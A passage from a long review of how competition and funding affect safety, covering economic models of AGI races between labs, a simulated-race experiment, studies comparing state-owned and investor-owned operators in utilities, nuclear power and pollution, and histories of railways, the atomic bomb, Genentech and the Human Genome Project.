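In Gan's model, adding labs makes the race more dangerous. Two labs put 11% of their compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. When there are four labs, they put in 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance rises to 81%. Each new lab in this comparison brings its own compute. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead divided a fixed pool of resources among firms trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. They also found that more firms meant more spending on speed and a greater risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives.

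They also identified a critical number of firms above which every firm races even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. In the University of Chicago Harris School's account of the paper (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

The same threshold determines whether more money makes the race safer. In the model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner. When only a few firms compete, they can also fund enough safety work to reduce the risk, but in a crowded race they increase it. If the model is right, a large inflow of investor funding is not dangerous in itself but may be if it is spread over many new competitors.

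The three economists also argued that a government-sponsored project could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful, provided it put safety ahead of speed. Their argument gives no reason to expect a state project to do so, and an agency with a deadline might compete on speed as private firms do.

They are more hopeful than Gan about restraint by one firm. According to the Harris School's account, a company that convincingly commits to moving cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize. With three labs and a prize worth three times each lab's remaining business, the other two don't change speed when one slows down slightly. They slow down if the prize is larger and speed up if it is smaller.

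The labs in Gan's model choose once and never react. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any moment while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate $g$, with 1 as the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is ahead of the threshold, and it ends both firms' profits for good. Each firm's profits grow at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrink at rate $\beta$ with its rival's. If $\lambda$ summarises how dangerous racing is, then firms starting level with the threshold face three possibilities:

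- if $\lambda < (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, racing is stable and permanent pacing is not;
- if $\lambda$ lies between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, both are stable;
- if $\lambda > (1-g)\alpha$, pacing is stable and perpetual racing is not.

Firms are therefore most likely to race when the danger is real but small. At intermediate levels of danger, they may race even though both would be better off pacing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slowed down while its rival kept racing would earn about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, so it races. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster. It is also easier for more patient firms, unless the risk is the same at every distance above the threshold.

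Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time until it deploys them. A firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can then build a lead before its rival notices, and if the delay is long enough, the firm gains by doing so. With $g = 0.5$, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard above the threshold, their formula gives the longest delay at which firms still pace as about 0.09 when the hazard is 0.6 and about 0.61 when it is 0.9. The unit of time is arbitrary, but the limit is about seven times as long in the more dangerous case. When the danger is small enough, firms will not pace even with the shortest delay.

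This seems to contradict Armstrong and his co-authors, who found that information makes a race more dangerous. In their model, teams choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other, so learning that a rival is close behind only gives a team a reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival who speeds up, but only if they see it happen. Transparency should therefore help most where the race is long and competitors can change course, and it may do harm in a short final sprint.

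### An experiment with a simulated race

Direct evidence on how people behave in technology races is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers, and 340 completed the study. Pairs of participants played rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and earned them more that round whatever the other player did. After five rounds, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last, and the player who was further ahead at the end won a prize worth £2.

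Choosing Unsafe put only a player's own earnings at risk. A setback could wipe out everything the winner had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. In the 90% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 45% chance of losing everything.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices from round 2 |
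|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Before collecting data, the two researchers registered a prediction that people would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, but participants did not. Participants' willingness to take risks, as measured by a choice among gambles, did not predict what they did in the race either. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people were behaving. That group chose Unsafe more often than the other two, by a margin that just reached statistical significance. But South Africans made up 67 of the 97 people in the 10% group and 24 of the 105 in the 60% group, and the differences between the groups were not significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

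The clearest pattern came from unplanned analyses. Participants had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if their opponent had chosen it in the previous round, after controlling for their own last choice and their position in the race. Those who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant ($p = 0.048$) and lost significance when the researchers left the player's first-round choice out of the regression. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates show the opposite pattern, with those further ahead somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again.

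Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. It also left out harm to others, since a setback hurt only the person who took the risk. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% changed almost nothing, which gives some reason to doubt that heavier penalties alone would make racers careful. But the prize was £2, so this is weak evidence about companies or governments.

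### Racing for weapons or prestige

None of these models includes investors. The players have a prize to win and a stake to lose, but no shareholders, lenders or limited liability. Replacing a firm with a ministry would not change the equations, so any difference between state and investor funding has to come from the parameter values.

State-backed and investor-backed races probably differ most in enmity. Limited liability caps an investor's losses, and a fund that owns shares in both competitors may hardly care which one wins. A government that fears an enemy's bomb may consider a rival's success nearly as bad as a disaster. In the two-team example, a leader who is 0.3 ahead could take every precaution if enmity were 0.3 or less, but would lower its safety level to 0.3 if enmity were complete. On this reasoning, military races between hostile states should be more reckless than commercial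 races with the same technology and lead.

The advantage of being first also varies with the prize. Prestige may go almost entirely to the winner, as it did in the race to land people on the Moon. In Gan's model, doubling the advantage of a head start raises capability research to its 95% ceiling and the risk to 81%. The military value of being first is less clear. A country that is second to build a nuclear weapon still gains a deterrent, but in wartime it may not survive long enough to finish one.

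The discount rate represents investors' demand for a return. Gan used 0.25% a month, or about 3% a year. If investors required 2% a month, roughly the 27% a year that a venture fund might hope for, the racing labs' threshold would rise from 8.25% to 13.5%, high enough to send them to the 95% ceiling. Even under a common rule, each month of delay would then have to achieve eight times as much. A state should be more patient than a fund, but war or an approaching election can make it just as impatient.

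Governments might also consider losses that firms ignore. Fudenberg and Koh assumed that firms care about a disaster only because of the profits they would lose, and noted that pacing would be easier if firms also considered the harm to society. A government that answers to the people at risk has a reason to consider that harm, but officials who cannot be sued or dismissed may not.

A common rule is much harder to impose on states than on companies, because no authority can bind two rival governments the way a government can bind every company in its territory. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, where pacing would have to rest on each side's fear of restarting the race. RAND, an American policy research organisation, reached a related conclusion from its own model of racing towards AGI, in which competitors have an incentive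 to favour speed until there are ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the global risks. A threat to resume racing works only if each side can see what the other is doing. Companies reveal much of their progress when they sell a product, but a classified weapons programme may reveal nothing until its first test, by which time a rival may have been racing for years.

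## Statistical comparisons of state-owned and investor-owned operators

In the race models, a company and a ministry differ only in the values assigned to prize, stake and patience. Real owners may differ in ways the models leave out. The best places to check are ordinary industries, such as water supply, hospitals and power generation, where governments and companies do the same job under the same inspectors. Few researchers have made that comparison directly. Most have compared one kind of private owner with another, which can show how investors' incentives affect safety but not whether a state would have done better.

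### Public agencies and private firms under the same law

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares public and private operators under two American laws. For the Clean Air Act, it covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, it covers, from 2010 to 2013, all 4,277 water utilities that served at least 10,000 people, 89% of them government-owned. The regressions compare public and private facilities of similar size in the same state and year, and control for past violations and incomes in the surrounding county.

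| Type of violation | Average rate | Extra violations at public facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of the Clean Air Act in a year | just over 11% of facilities | 9% |
| High-priority breach of the Clean Air Act | just over 5% of facilities | 20% |
| Drinking water: health violations | 0.15 per utility per year | 14% |
| Drinking water: monitoring violations | 0.69 per utility per year | 29% |

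All four gaps are statistically significant, though the two for clean air are only about one percentage point each. The largest gap is for monitoring violations, such as failing to take water samples or to report the results on time. Konisky and Teodoro consider these a better test of management than breaches of health limits, which can happen because a utility draws its water from a dirty river.

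Their explanation is political: a company can usually pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, whereas the manager of a city waterworks has to persuade elected officials to fund it. Regulators can also threaten to close a company, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not credibly threaten to close the Navy. Public agencies also have allies in legislatures. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power producer, lost a series of administrative and court battles over its Tellico Dam and then won an exemption through legislation.

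Public power plants and hospitals that violated the Clean Air Act were also about 20% less likely to pay a fine than private ones, a gap of roughly five percentage points. The gaps in sanctions of any kind under the Act and in formal action against water utilities were small enough to be due to chance. These results partly support the theoretical prediction that financial penalties deter public agencies less than firms. A fine on a city waterworks falls on the residents whom the regulator is supposed to protect, which gives the regulator a reason not to impose it.

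When Konisky and Teodoro widened the clean-air sample from power plants and hospitals to every type of large polluter, the gap was no longer significant. Part of the gap may also come from harder conditions, because governments sometimes run facilities that no company wants, although the controls for local poverty and unemployment should capture some of this. Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec (2008) concluded from an earlier analysis of water systems that ownership made little difference. Konisky and Teodoro consider those figures broadly consistent with their own after allowing for differences in method.

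Local governments owned most of the public operators in this sample, including 302 of the 346 public power plants and 3,605 of the 3,797 public water utilities. The federal government owned 15 of the plants. A municipal water utility that charges its customers is a poor proxy for a ministry with a secret weapons budget. The private group is not purely investor-owned either, because many private American hospitals are charities without shareholders.

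The results also do not contradict Hart and his co-authors, who feared that private contractors would cut quality in ways that no contract forbids, because a count of violations covers only what the rules forbid. *Production and Externalities* (Chen and Wittry, 2026) gives the aggressive marketing of opioids as an example of a business decision that regulators find hard to observe and whose social cost far exceeds any legal liability. A drug company could cause such harm without committing any emissions violations.

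Evidence on water pollution agrees with Konisky and Teodoro's results but is cruder. Davies and Probst reported in *Regulating Government* (2001) that public bodies were more likely than private ones to violate the Clean Water Act and accounted for two-thirds of the major facilities in significant breach of it. The two-thirds figure proves little by itself, since towns run most of the country's sewage works. Davies and Probst also warned that the data were too poor for a full comparison.

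These findings do not directly imply that public utilities should be sold to investors. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), one of the researchers says privatisation "could be a solution, but it has to be put in context", and mentions stronger incentives and more help for public agencies as alternatives.

### Reactors sold to merchant owners

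Nuclear power is the most dangerous technology with good statistics on ownership. From the late 1990s, many American states deregulated their electricity markets, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to merchant generators, independent companies that sell power at market prices. The sellers were mostly investor-owned too, although American writers call them "public utilities" because a public regulator sets their prices. Studies of these sales therefore compare two kinds of private owner and cannot show how a state would have run the same reactors.

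Under price regulation, customers bore much of the cost of an idle reactor, and after the sales shareholders did. Picker (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, puts the profit from one more hour of operation at about $120,000, so a week's outage would cost a merchant owner some $20 million. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10% improvement in operating performance, mainly because outages became shorter. They valued the extra output at $2.5 billion a year. The industry consolidated over the same years until three companies controlled a third of nuclear capacity, so some of the gain may have come from companies learning to run many reactors rather than from market prices.

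Shorter outages could mean better maintenance or skipped maintenance. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this with a difference-in-differences design. She compared the change in safety at reactors that utilities sold with the change over the same period at reactors they kept, which removes any nationwide trend. Her measures were unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' radiation exposure. If anything, safety improved at the sold reactors, even as they produced more power. But unsafe events are rare, and Hausman calls her estimates noisy.

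Hausman argues that merchant owners improved their management and maintenance because a malfunction that shuts the reactor costs them a great deal of profit. This depends on a regulator that is willing to close an unsafe plant. Without one, the same incentive could just as well lead a manager to keep the reactor running with a suspect valve. Hausman expects the result to weaken if regulation becomes less strict, and perhaps also at a plant close to retirement, whose owner has few future profits to protect.

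Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the evidence on unplanned shutdowns and found a much smaller and less significant effect after correcting what they considered problems with the data and method. The effect became insignificant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied in the same journal, in *Comment*. Even on Lei and Tsai's figures, the sales did not make unplanned shutdowns more common. The evidence that market incentives improved safety is considerably weaker than the evidence that they did no visible damage.

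Counts of safety events also depend on how operators report them. Bizet (2017) studied significant safety events at French nuclear stations and found that closer local monitoring made managers follow the reporting guidelines more faithfully but did not change how much care they took. Closer monitoring can therefore make a plant look less safe. Differences in reporting matter less for emergency shutdowns, which are hard to hide, than for minor faults. They would be a serious problem in a comparison between countries, where a state-owned and a private operator may follow different reporting rules.

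### Listed companies, private companies and shielded parents

Investors differ in how closely they watch a company and how soon they want their money. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales predicted that companies with many small shareholders would drift away from decent behaviour that costs money, because no single shareholder feels responsible when voting. Shive and Forster (2019), in *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, tested this on greenhouse gases, which cost money to cut and harm the polluter very little. They matched the accounts of 2,345 American companies to EPA records for 2007 to 2016, and separated independent private firms from those owned by private equity funds.

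After adjusting for industry, state, year, size and debt, Shive and Forster found that independent private firms emitted about 33% less than comparable listed companies. In a smaller register that covers the heaviest emitters, the gap was 72%. Firms owned by private equity funds were much like listed ones. The independent firms also faced fewer EPA actions and penalties, though that result weakened when Shive and Forster paired each private firm with a similar listed one.

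The comparison depends heavily on the adjustments, because before them the independent firms emitted more per dollar of revenue than listed ones. Among electricity companies, where output in megawatt-hours is a better measure than revenue, the gap was only about a fifth, and half of that disappeared once Shive and Forster allowed for the age of the generators. Private firms made up about a tenth of the sample with emissions data, and the most common kind of private energy firm was the customer-owned cooperative. The result may therefore reflect customer ownership as much as investors' decisions to keep a firm off the stock exchange.

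Among the listed companies, Shive and Forster also found that those with ten percentage points more of their shares held by mutual funds emitted about 10% less, either because the funds pressed for cleaner operations or because they bought shares in cleaner companies. Each additional board member was associated with about 7% lower emissions, which fits poorly with the idea that a few people who feel personally responsible behave best. The evidence on short-term earnings pressure was mixed. Among the heaviest emitters, a firm with debts one percentage point higher relative to its assets emitted about 2% more. This fits the theory that owners pollute more when they have less of their own money at stake, but firms with older and dirtier plants may simply borrow more.

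*Firm Ownership and Pollution*, a more recent working paper, presents a theory that predicts the opposite of Hart and Zingales's. If a company spends $10 million on cleaner equipment, someone who owns a tenth of it loses $1 million, while someone who owns a millionth loses $10, and both breathe the same air. Small shareholders should therefore vote for more spending on pollution control than large ones. The two theories differ on whether small shareholders take this into account when they vote.

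A court ruling allows a sharper test of the effects of limited liability. Some appeals courts had been more willing than others to hold parent companies liable for their subsidiaries' cleanup costs under the federal law on contaminated land. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court overruled the stricter courts. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared subsidiaries in the regions where parents gained protection with subsidiaries where the law hardly changed. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% where parents gained protection. The plants did not produce more, but they invested less in pollution control. Production-related abatement fell by 15% to 17%, according to Sussman's (2019) commentary on the research, *Discussion*.

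The details fit Shavell's account of injurers who cannot pay for the harm they cause. According to Akey and Appel's presentation of the results, the less solvent subsidiaries drove the increase in emissions. These companies are the most likely to leave clean-up costs unpaid, and the ruling made it harder to recover those costs from the parent. Akey and Appel reported in an early draft that shares in the most exposed parent companies rose by more than 1% on the ruling, so investors apparently recognized its value immediately. That draft put the rise in emissions at 10%, slightly above the published range.

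Companies estimate their own toxic releases, and the EPA warns that its register of these releases varies widely in accuracy. Shive and Forster avoided the register for that reason. Inaccurate estimates could produce Akey and Appel's result only if the quality of reporting also changed in the affected regions after 1998.

Shareholders can also push companies to pollute less. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, 2019) found that companies cut toxic releases and greenhouse gases after environmental activist investors targeted them. They did this by spending on new pollution controls rather than by producing less, and the air improved within a mile of their plants. Investor funding thus led to more pollution in one setting and less in another, depending on what investors stood to lose and what they asked for.

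### Share listings, hot markets and research

Funding can also affect how adventurous a company's research is. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compares companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. Firms may withdraw because they are weak, so the study uses swings in the NASDAQ share index after the filing, which lead some firms to withdraw for reasons unrelated to their research. After an IPO, a company's new patents received fewer citations, some of its best inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. Listed companies partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying technology from outside.

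*Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) compares start-ups that received their first venture money in hot markets, when many investors were competing to fund young companies, with other start-ups. Those funded in hot markets were more likely to go bankrupt, but the ones among them that reached the stock market were worth more on their first day of trading and held more patents, which other inventors cited more often. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf concluded that plentiful capital lets investors back riskier and more novel ideas, rather than simply worse ones. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, easy refinancing attracts poor projects, whereas here the expectation of further money seems to have led to more breakthroughs as well as more failures.

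Both studies measure commercial risk, the chance that investors lose their money, and not the chance that anyone else is hurt. A start-up with a novel gene therapy may be riskier for both its backers and the public, but one with a novel payment system is risky only for its backers and a few customers. The studies are therefore evidence about how boldly investors fund new technology, and only indirectly about how carefully the builders handle it.

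### From routine violations to rare disasters

None of these researchers counted catastrophes, because they are too rare to support a useful comparison. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident each year under a careful owner and twice that chance under a careless one. Fifty reactors running for ten years would then have a 95% chance of no accident under careful owners and a 90% chance under careless ones, so ten years without an accident would be almost no evidence of which kind of owner was in charge. Detecting the doubled risk reliably, by the usual statistical standards, would take about 230,000 reactor-years under each kind of owner, or 4,600 years with fifty reactors apiece.

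Researchers use smaller events instead. Hausman presumes that malfunctions and fires rise and fall with the risk of disaster. This is reasonable, since poor maintenance should make both small events and disasters more likely, but an owner has different reasons to prevent the two. A merchant owner bears the whole $20 million cost of a week's outage, whereas the Price-Anderson cap limits what it would owe after a disaster. An owner could therefore be excellent at avoiding shutdowns and still spend too little on preventing a meltdown. Hausman says that limited liability leaves plant owners with too little private incentive to be safe. The cap applied to the reactors both before and after the sales, so her comparison cannot measure the cap's effect.

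Konisky and Teodoro's results concern routine violations, such as late water samples, which are weak evidence of how officials would act if a mistake could kill thousands and end their careers. Shive and Forster's results on greenhouse gas emissions are even weaker evidence. Emissions are steady and almost certain to cause harm, so the results concern how much harm owners will tolerate rather than how large a risk they will take.

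Akey and Appel's study comes closest to testing the theory for catastrophes, because it concerns bills too large for the company to pay. But it measured routine pollution, and a 5% to 9% rise in toxic releases cannot be converted into a change in the chance of an explosion. None of these studies includes the equivalent test for governments, which would compare agencies before and after a change in their immunity from lawsuits.

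## Case histories of speed in railways, the atomic bomb and biotechnology

Violation counts are of little use for judging how fast people build something, and of no use for technologies that nobody has built before. Histories of the railways, the atomic bomb and biotechnology provide some of the missing evidence. In each case a fast pace might have come from plentiful money, from an outside deadline such as a war, or from fear that a rival would finish first. The best evidence comes from moments when one of these factors changed and the others stayed roughly the same.

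### Railways

Shareholders paid for almost all of Britain's railways. Parliament passed a separate Act for each line, allowing the company to sell shares and buy land compulsorily. During the "railway mania" of the mid-1840s, investors could buy shares with a small deposit and owe the rest. Parliament passed more than 260 such Acts in 1846 alone, and companies never built about a third of the authorised lines. The network still grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to 6,000 in 1850, and spending on railway building peaked in 1847 at roughly 7% of Britain's national income.

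American companies relied more on bonds, many of which Europeans bought, and on government help. For the first line across the continent, Congress gave the two builders land and lent them between $16,000 and $48,000 in government bonds for each mile of track they finished. Each mile one company built reduced the subsidy left for the other. Their tracks met in Utah in 1869, seven years before the legal deadline.

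Across the American rail network, access to money explains the pace of construction better than rivalry does. Companies laid about 7,500 miles of track in 1872. A financial panic in 1873 cut off much of their credit, and in 1875 they laid about 1,600 miles, although they still had the same competitors. Credit was not the only cause of the decline, because the depression that followed the panic also reduced the traffic that a new line could expect.

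The railways were built carelessly as well as fast. McDonald (1993), in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, a history for the American railway safety regulator, describes bridges that collapsed under heavier trains, boilers that exploded and track that nobody maintained properly. A bridge collapse at Ashtabula, Ohio, killed 86 people in 1876, but most deaths happened one or two at a time. Workers joined freight cars by standing between them and guiding a link into place by hand, and stopped trains by walking along the car roofs turning brake wheels. In 1893, one in 115 American trainmen, the crews who did this work, died on the job, and one in nine was injured. That death rate implies about 1,560 deaths among trainmen alone. The *Railroad Gazette* had counted only 627 railway deaths in the previous year, presumably because it left out most accidents other than train wrecks.

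British railways were much safer for their workers, as figures from Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, show.

| Deaths per 1,000 workers | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All British railway workers | 1.14 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| All American railway workers | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.50 |
| British trainmen | 4.26 | 3.22 | 2.21 |
| American trainmen | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |

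Investors owned both networks, so investor funding cannot explain the gap. Aldrich attributes it partly to geography. Long distances and light traffic led American companies to spend less on track and signals. These companies also carried mostly freight, which was more dangerous to handle than passengers. The law also made accidents cheap for the railways. Courts usually rejected a claim if the worker had accepted the risk, had been partly at fault or had been hurt by a fellow employee's mistake. A death cost a railway perhaps $200, or less than $2 a year for each trainman at the 1893 death rate.

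Better equipment had been available for less time than is usually claimed. George Westinghouse patented his first air brake in 1869, and by 1880 railways had fitted his automatic version to 2,211 locomotives and 7,224 cars, according to the Linda Hall Library's *The Transcontinental Railroad*. But it did not work on long freight trains until he modified it in about 1887, and Ely Janney's automatic coupler became available at roughly the same time. Companies generally opposed safety laws because of the cost. Coordination was also difficult because freight cars travelled over many companies' lines, and a new coupler was of little use until other cars had a matching one. Several states passed conflicting rules, and by 1891 almost everyone involved agreed that something had to be done.

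The Safety Appliance Act of March 1893 (U.S. Congress, *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*) gave companies until January 1898 to fit power brakes and automatic couplers. The regulator then granted extensions until August 1900. The penalty was $100 per violation. Based on McDonald's figures, coupling deaths fell from 1.73 per thousand trainmen in 1893 to 0.70 in 1908. The Act probably caused only part of this decline, because companies had begun fitting the equipment after 1888 to raise productivity, and the largest single drop came in 1894, when a depression had reduced traffic and the deadline was years away.

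Between 1895 and 1901, deaths from coupling and from working the brakes fell from 3.64 to 2.81 per thousand American trainmen, but other hazards grew and the trainmen's total death rate rose from 6.45 to 7.35. In 1907 the railways killed nearly 12,000 passengers, workers and others, according to the publisher's summary of *Death Rode the Rails* (Aldrich, 2010). A federal law of 1908 then removed many of the companies' legal defences, and the cost of a worker's death rose to about $2,000. Railway workers' death rates fell steadily after 1910. Aldrich credits much of the long decline in industrial injuries to laws that made accidents more expensive.

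Britain also waited for a law on continuous brakes, which act on every carriage at once. Government inspectors had long urged companies to fit them, and Parliament made them compulsory on passenger trains in 1889, within three months of a collision near Armagh that killed about 80 people.

### The atomic bomb

The American government paid for the atomic bomb, though very little at first. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, which the physicist Leo Szilard had helped to write, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build one. The government formed a committee and, early in 1940, granted $6,000 for materials. Roosevelt approved a full effort only in October 1941, after British scientists had concluded that a bomb could be built in time to affect the war. The army took charge in 1942, physicists in Chicago achieved the first chain reaction that December, and the first bomb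 exploded at the Trinity site in New Mexico on 16 July 1945.

The U.S. government moved slowly on the atomic bomb for two years, then very fast. Its taxing power was the same throughout, but it increased funding once it believed that a bomb could matter in the war. The project cost about $2 billion, and spending in the peak year was about 0.4% of national output. British investors had put a far larger share of their country's income into railways in 1847, so the bomb project's speed came from having first claim on whatever it needed, not from taking an unusually large share of national wealth.

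The project's leaders also spent money to save time. A bomb needs either plutonium, which reactors make, or uranium-235, which is less than 1% of natural uranium and very hard to separate from the rest. In December 1942 the leaders committed to full-scale plants for plutonium and for two methods of separating uranium, before any of the three had worked beyond laboratory scale. Each uranium plant cost about $500 million. If each route had an independent 50% chance of working in time, backing all three instead of one would have cut the chance of failure from one in two to one in eight.

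All the routes ran into trouble. The two uranium plants struggled, so in 1944 the army hurriedly built a third that used another method, then ran the plants in sequence, each feeding the next. That year scientists at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, found that plutonium from reactors would go off too early in the simple bomb they had planned. They reorganised the laboratory around a much harder design, which crushes the plutonium inward with explosives. An investor seeking a return would have found it hard to justify this duplication, because any route that proved unnecessary would have been a loss.

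The builders accepted unusual risks at Trinity. Edward Teller had suggested in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues went ahead after calculating that this was practically impossible. Thunderstorms delayed the test by about ninety minutes, but its managers did not postpone it to another day, partly because President Truman was about to open talks with Stalin at Potsdam and wanted to know whether the bomb worked. The army kept soldiers ready to evacuate nearby families but did not warn the families, and fallout reached people downwind. At Los Alamos, physicists brought pieces of plutonium close to a chain reaction by hand. Two of them died in accidents in 1945 and 1946, and the laboratory then switched to remote control for such experiments. The main danger from open-air testing lasted until 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union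 signed a treaty banning it.

Fear of a German bomb explains why scientists pressed for the project, but it does not explain the final year well. Germany's leaders had decided against a full-scale programme in 1942, and by the end of 1944 American intelligence officers in Europe had found that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned, but hardly anyone joined him. Work did not slow after Germany surrendered, ten weeks before the test. The war with Japan continued, and managers who had spent $2 billion, mostly without the knowledge of Congress, had their own reasons to produce a weapon before it ended. Wartime urgency therefore accounts for the speed better than rivalry does. The race models are built around a real rival, but a mistaken belief in one was enough to start this project.

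### Genentech and the rules on gene splicing

Genentech, the first famous biotechnology company, started with far less money. Robert Swanson, a young venture capitalist, and the biochemist Herbert Boyer founded it in 1976 to make medicines by putting human genes into bacteria. The venture firm Kleiner & Perkins initially invested $100,000. Its partner Thomas Perkins wanted to test the riskiest idea cheaply, so Genentech paid academic laboratories to do the first experiments instead of building its own. This work produced a small human hormone in bacteria in 1977 and human insulin in 1978. Genentech sold shares to the public in 1980, raising about $35 million, and American regulators approved the insulin in 1982. The bomb's managers had spent heavily on several routes at once to save time, while Genentech's backers released money only as each step succeeded.

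Many scientists feared that bacteria with foreign genes might escape and cause disease. Biologists paused some experiments in 1974, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency, issued containment rules. The rules applied to researchers with federal grants but not to private companies. Genentech promised to follow them anyway. It gained time by building its insulin gene from chemicals, because the rules for such genes were less strict than for genes copied from human cells. A rival Harvard group that used natural human DNA had to take its experiment to a British military laboratory with the strictest containment.

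The rivalry probably hurried both groups, but Genentech also had investors to satisfy, and the two pressures are hard to separate. The feared disasters did not happen, and NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978. Most of the restrictions ended because confidence grew that the hazard was small, not because of any penalty.

### The genome race

Sequencing a genome, or reading the order of the chemical letters in an organism's DNA, endangers nobody directly, but the Human Genome Project shows what can happen when a public programme gains a private rival halfway through. The project began in 1990 and aimed to read all 3 billion letters of human DNA by 2005, at a cost of about $3 billion. American government agencies were its largest funders, and the Wellcome Trust, a charity, paid for most of the British share.

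In May 1998 the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer put up $300 million or more for a new company, later named Celera. The company's leader, Craig Venter, promised to sequence the genome in three years. The public project then changed its targets twice within a year.

| Date | Public draft | Public finished sequence | Celera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before May 1998 | none planned | 2005 | not yet founded |
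| September 1998 | end of 2001 | 2003 | 2001 |
| March 1999 | spring 2000 | 2003 | 2001 |
| Outcome | announced June 2000, published February 2001 | April 2003 | draft announced June 2000, published February 2001 |

Official explanations left out the rival. The US National Human Genome Research Institute's *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project* (March 1999) credited three years of pilot work and announced awards of $81.6 million to three laboratories. *UK & America accelerate Human Genome Project for year 2000* (1999), from Britain's Sanger Centre, credited pooled expertise and greater resources, including £48 million that the Wellcome Trust released for the next twelve months.

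Others gave Celera more of the credit. The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003* described the new targets set in 1998 as a response to the company, and BioCentury's *Celera declares the sequencing race irrelevant* (1999) said Celera had probably started the "arms race". The Progress Educational Trust's *Human Genome Project ahead of schedule* reported that John Sulston, the Sanger Centre's director, conceded in 1999 that the private effort had helped to raise the temperature.

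Sulston (2002), *The Common Thread*, a memoir written with Georgina Ferry, supports the second view. It describes laboratory heads in the public project who expected Congress to ask why it should pay for something a company would finish first. In 1999 Francis Collins, who ran the American programme, told foreign partners that some in Congress wanted to shut it down. Rivalry therefore sped up the public project partly by threatening its funding. Sulston disliked Celera's plans and is not a neutral witness, but he had little reason to exaggerate the company's effect on his own side.

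The Wellcome Trust doubled the Sanger Centre's funding on 13 May 1998, five days after Celera's plans became known, but Sulston's team had prepared the request before hearing of the company. Faster sequencing machines were also about to reach the market, and the public laboratories intended to buy them in any case. The two years cut from the schedule are therefore best read as an upper limit on Celera's effect.

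The public laboratories agreed to go faster by publishing a rough draft of the human genome and filling its gaps later. Some of their own scientists objected that this would separate reading the sequence from checking it. Newspapers had reported, misleadingly, that Celera would sequence the genome for about a tenth of the public budget. Celera planned only a draft, and the $3 billion public budget also covered other organisms, new technology and research on ethics.

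Perkin-Elmer stood to gain from the race whichever side won, because it made the sequencing machines that both sides bought, at $300,000 each. Sulston quotes its chief executive, Tony White, telling *Forbes* that the day after announcing Celera "we set off an arms race". The machine business reported sales of more than $1 billion in the following year.

The two sides also differed in secrecy. Public laboratories had to post new data online within 24 hours. Celera let academics use its data for free for non-commercial work, but drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to develop a product needed a licence. Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, measured the effect of these terms on the 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total, that they covered until the public project resequenced them in 2002 or 2003.

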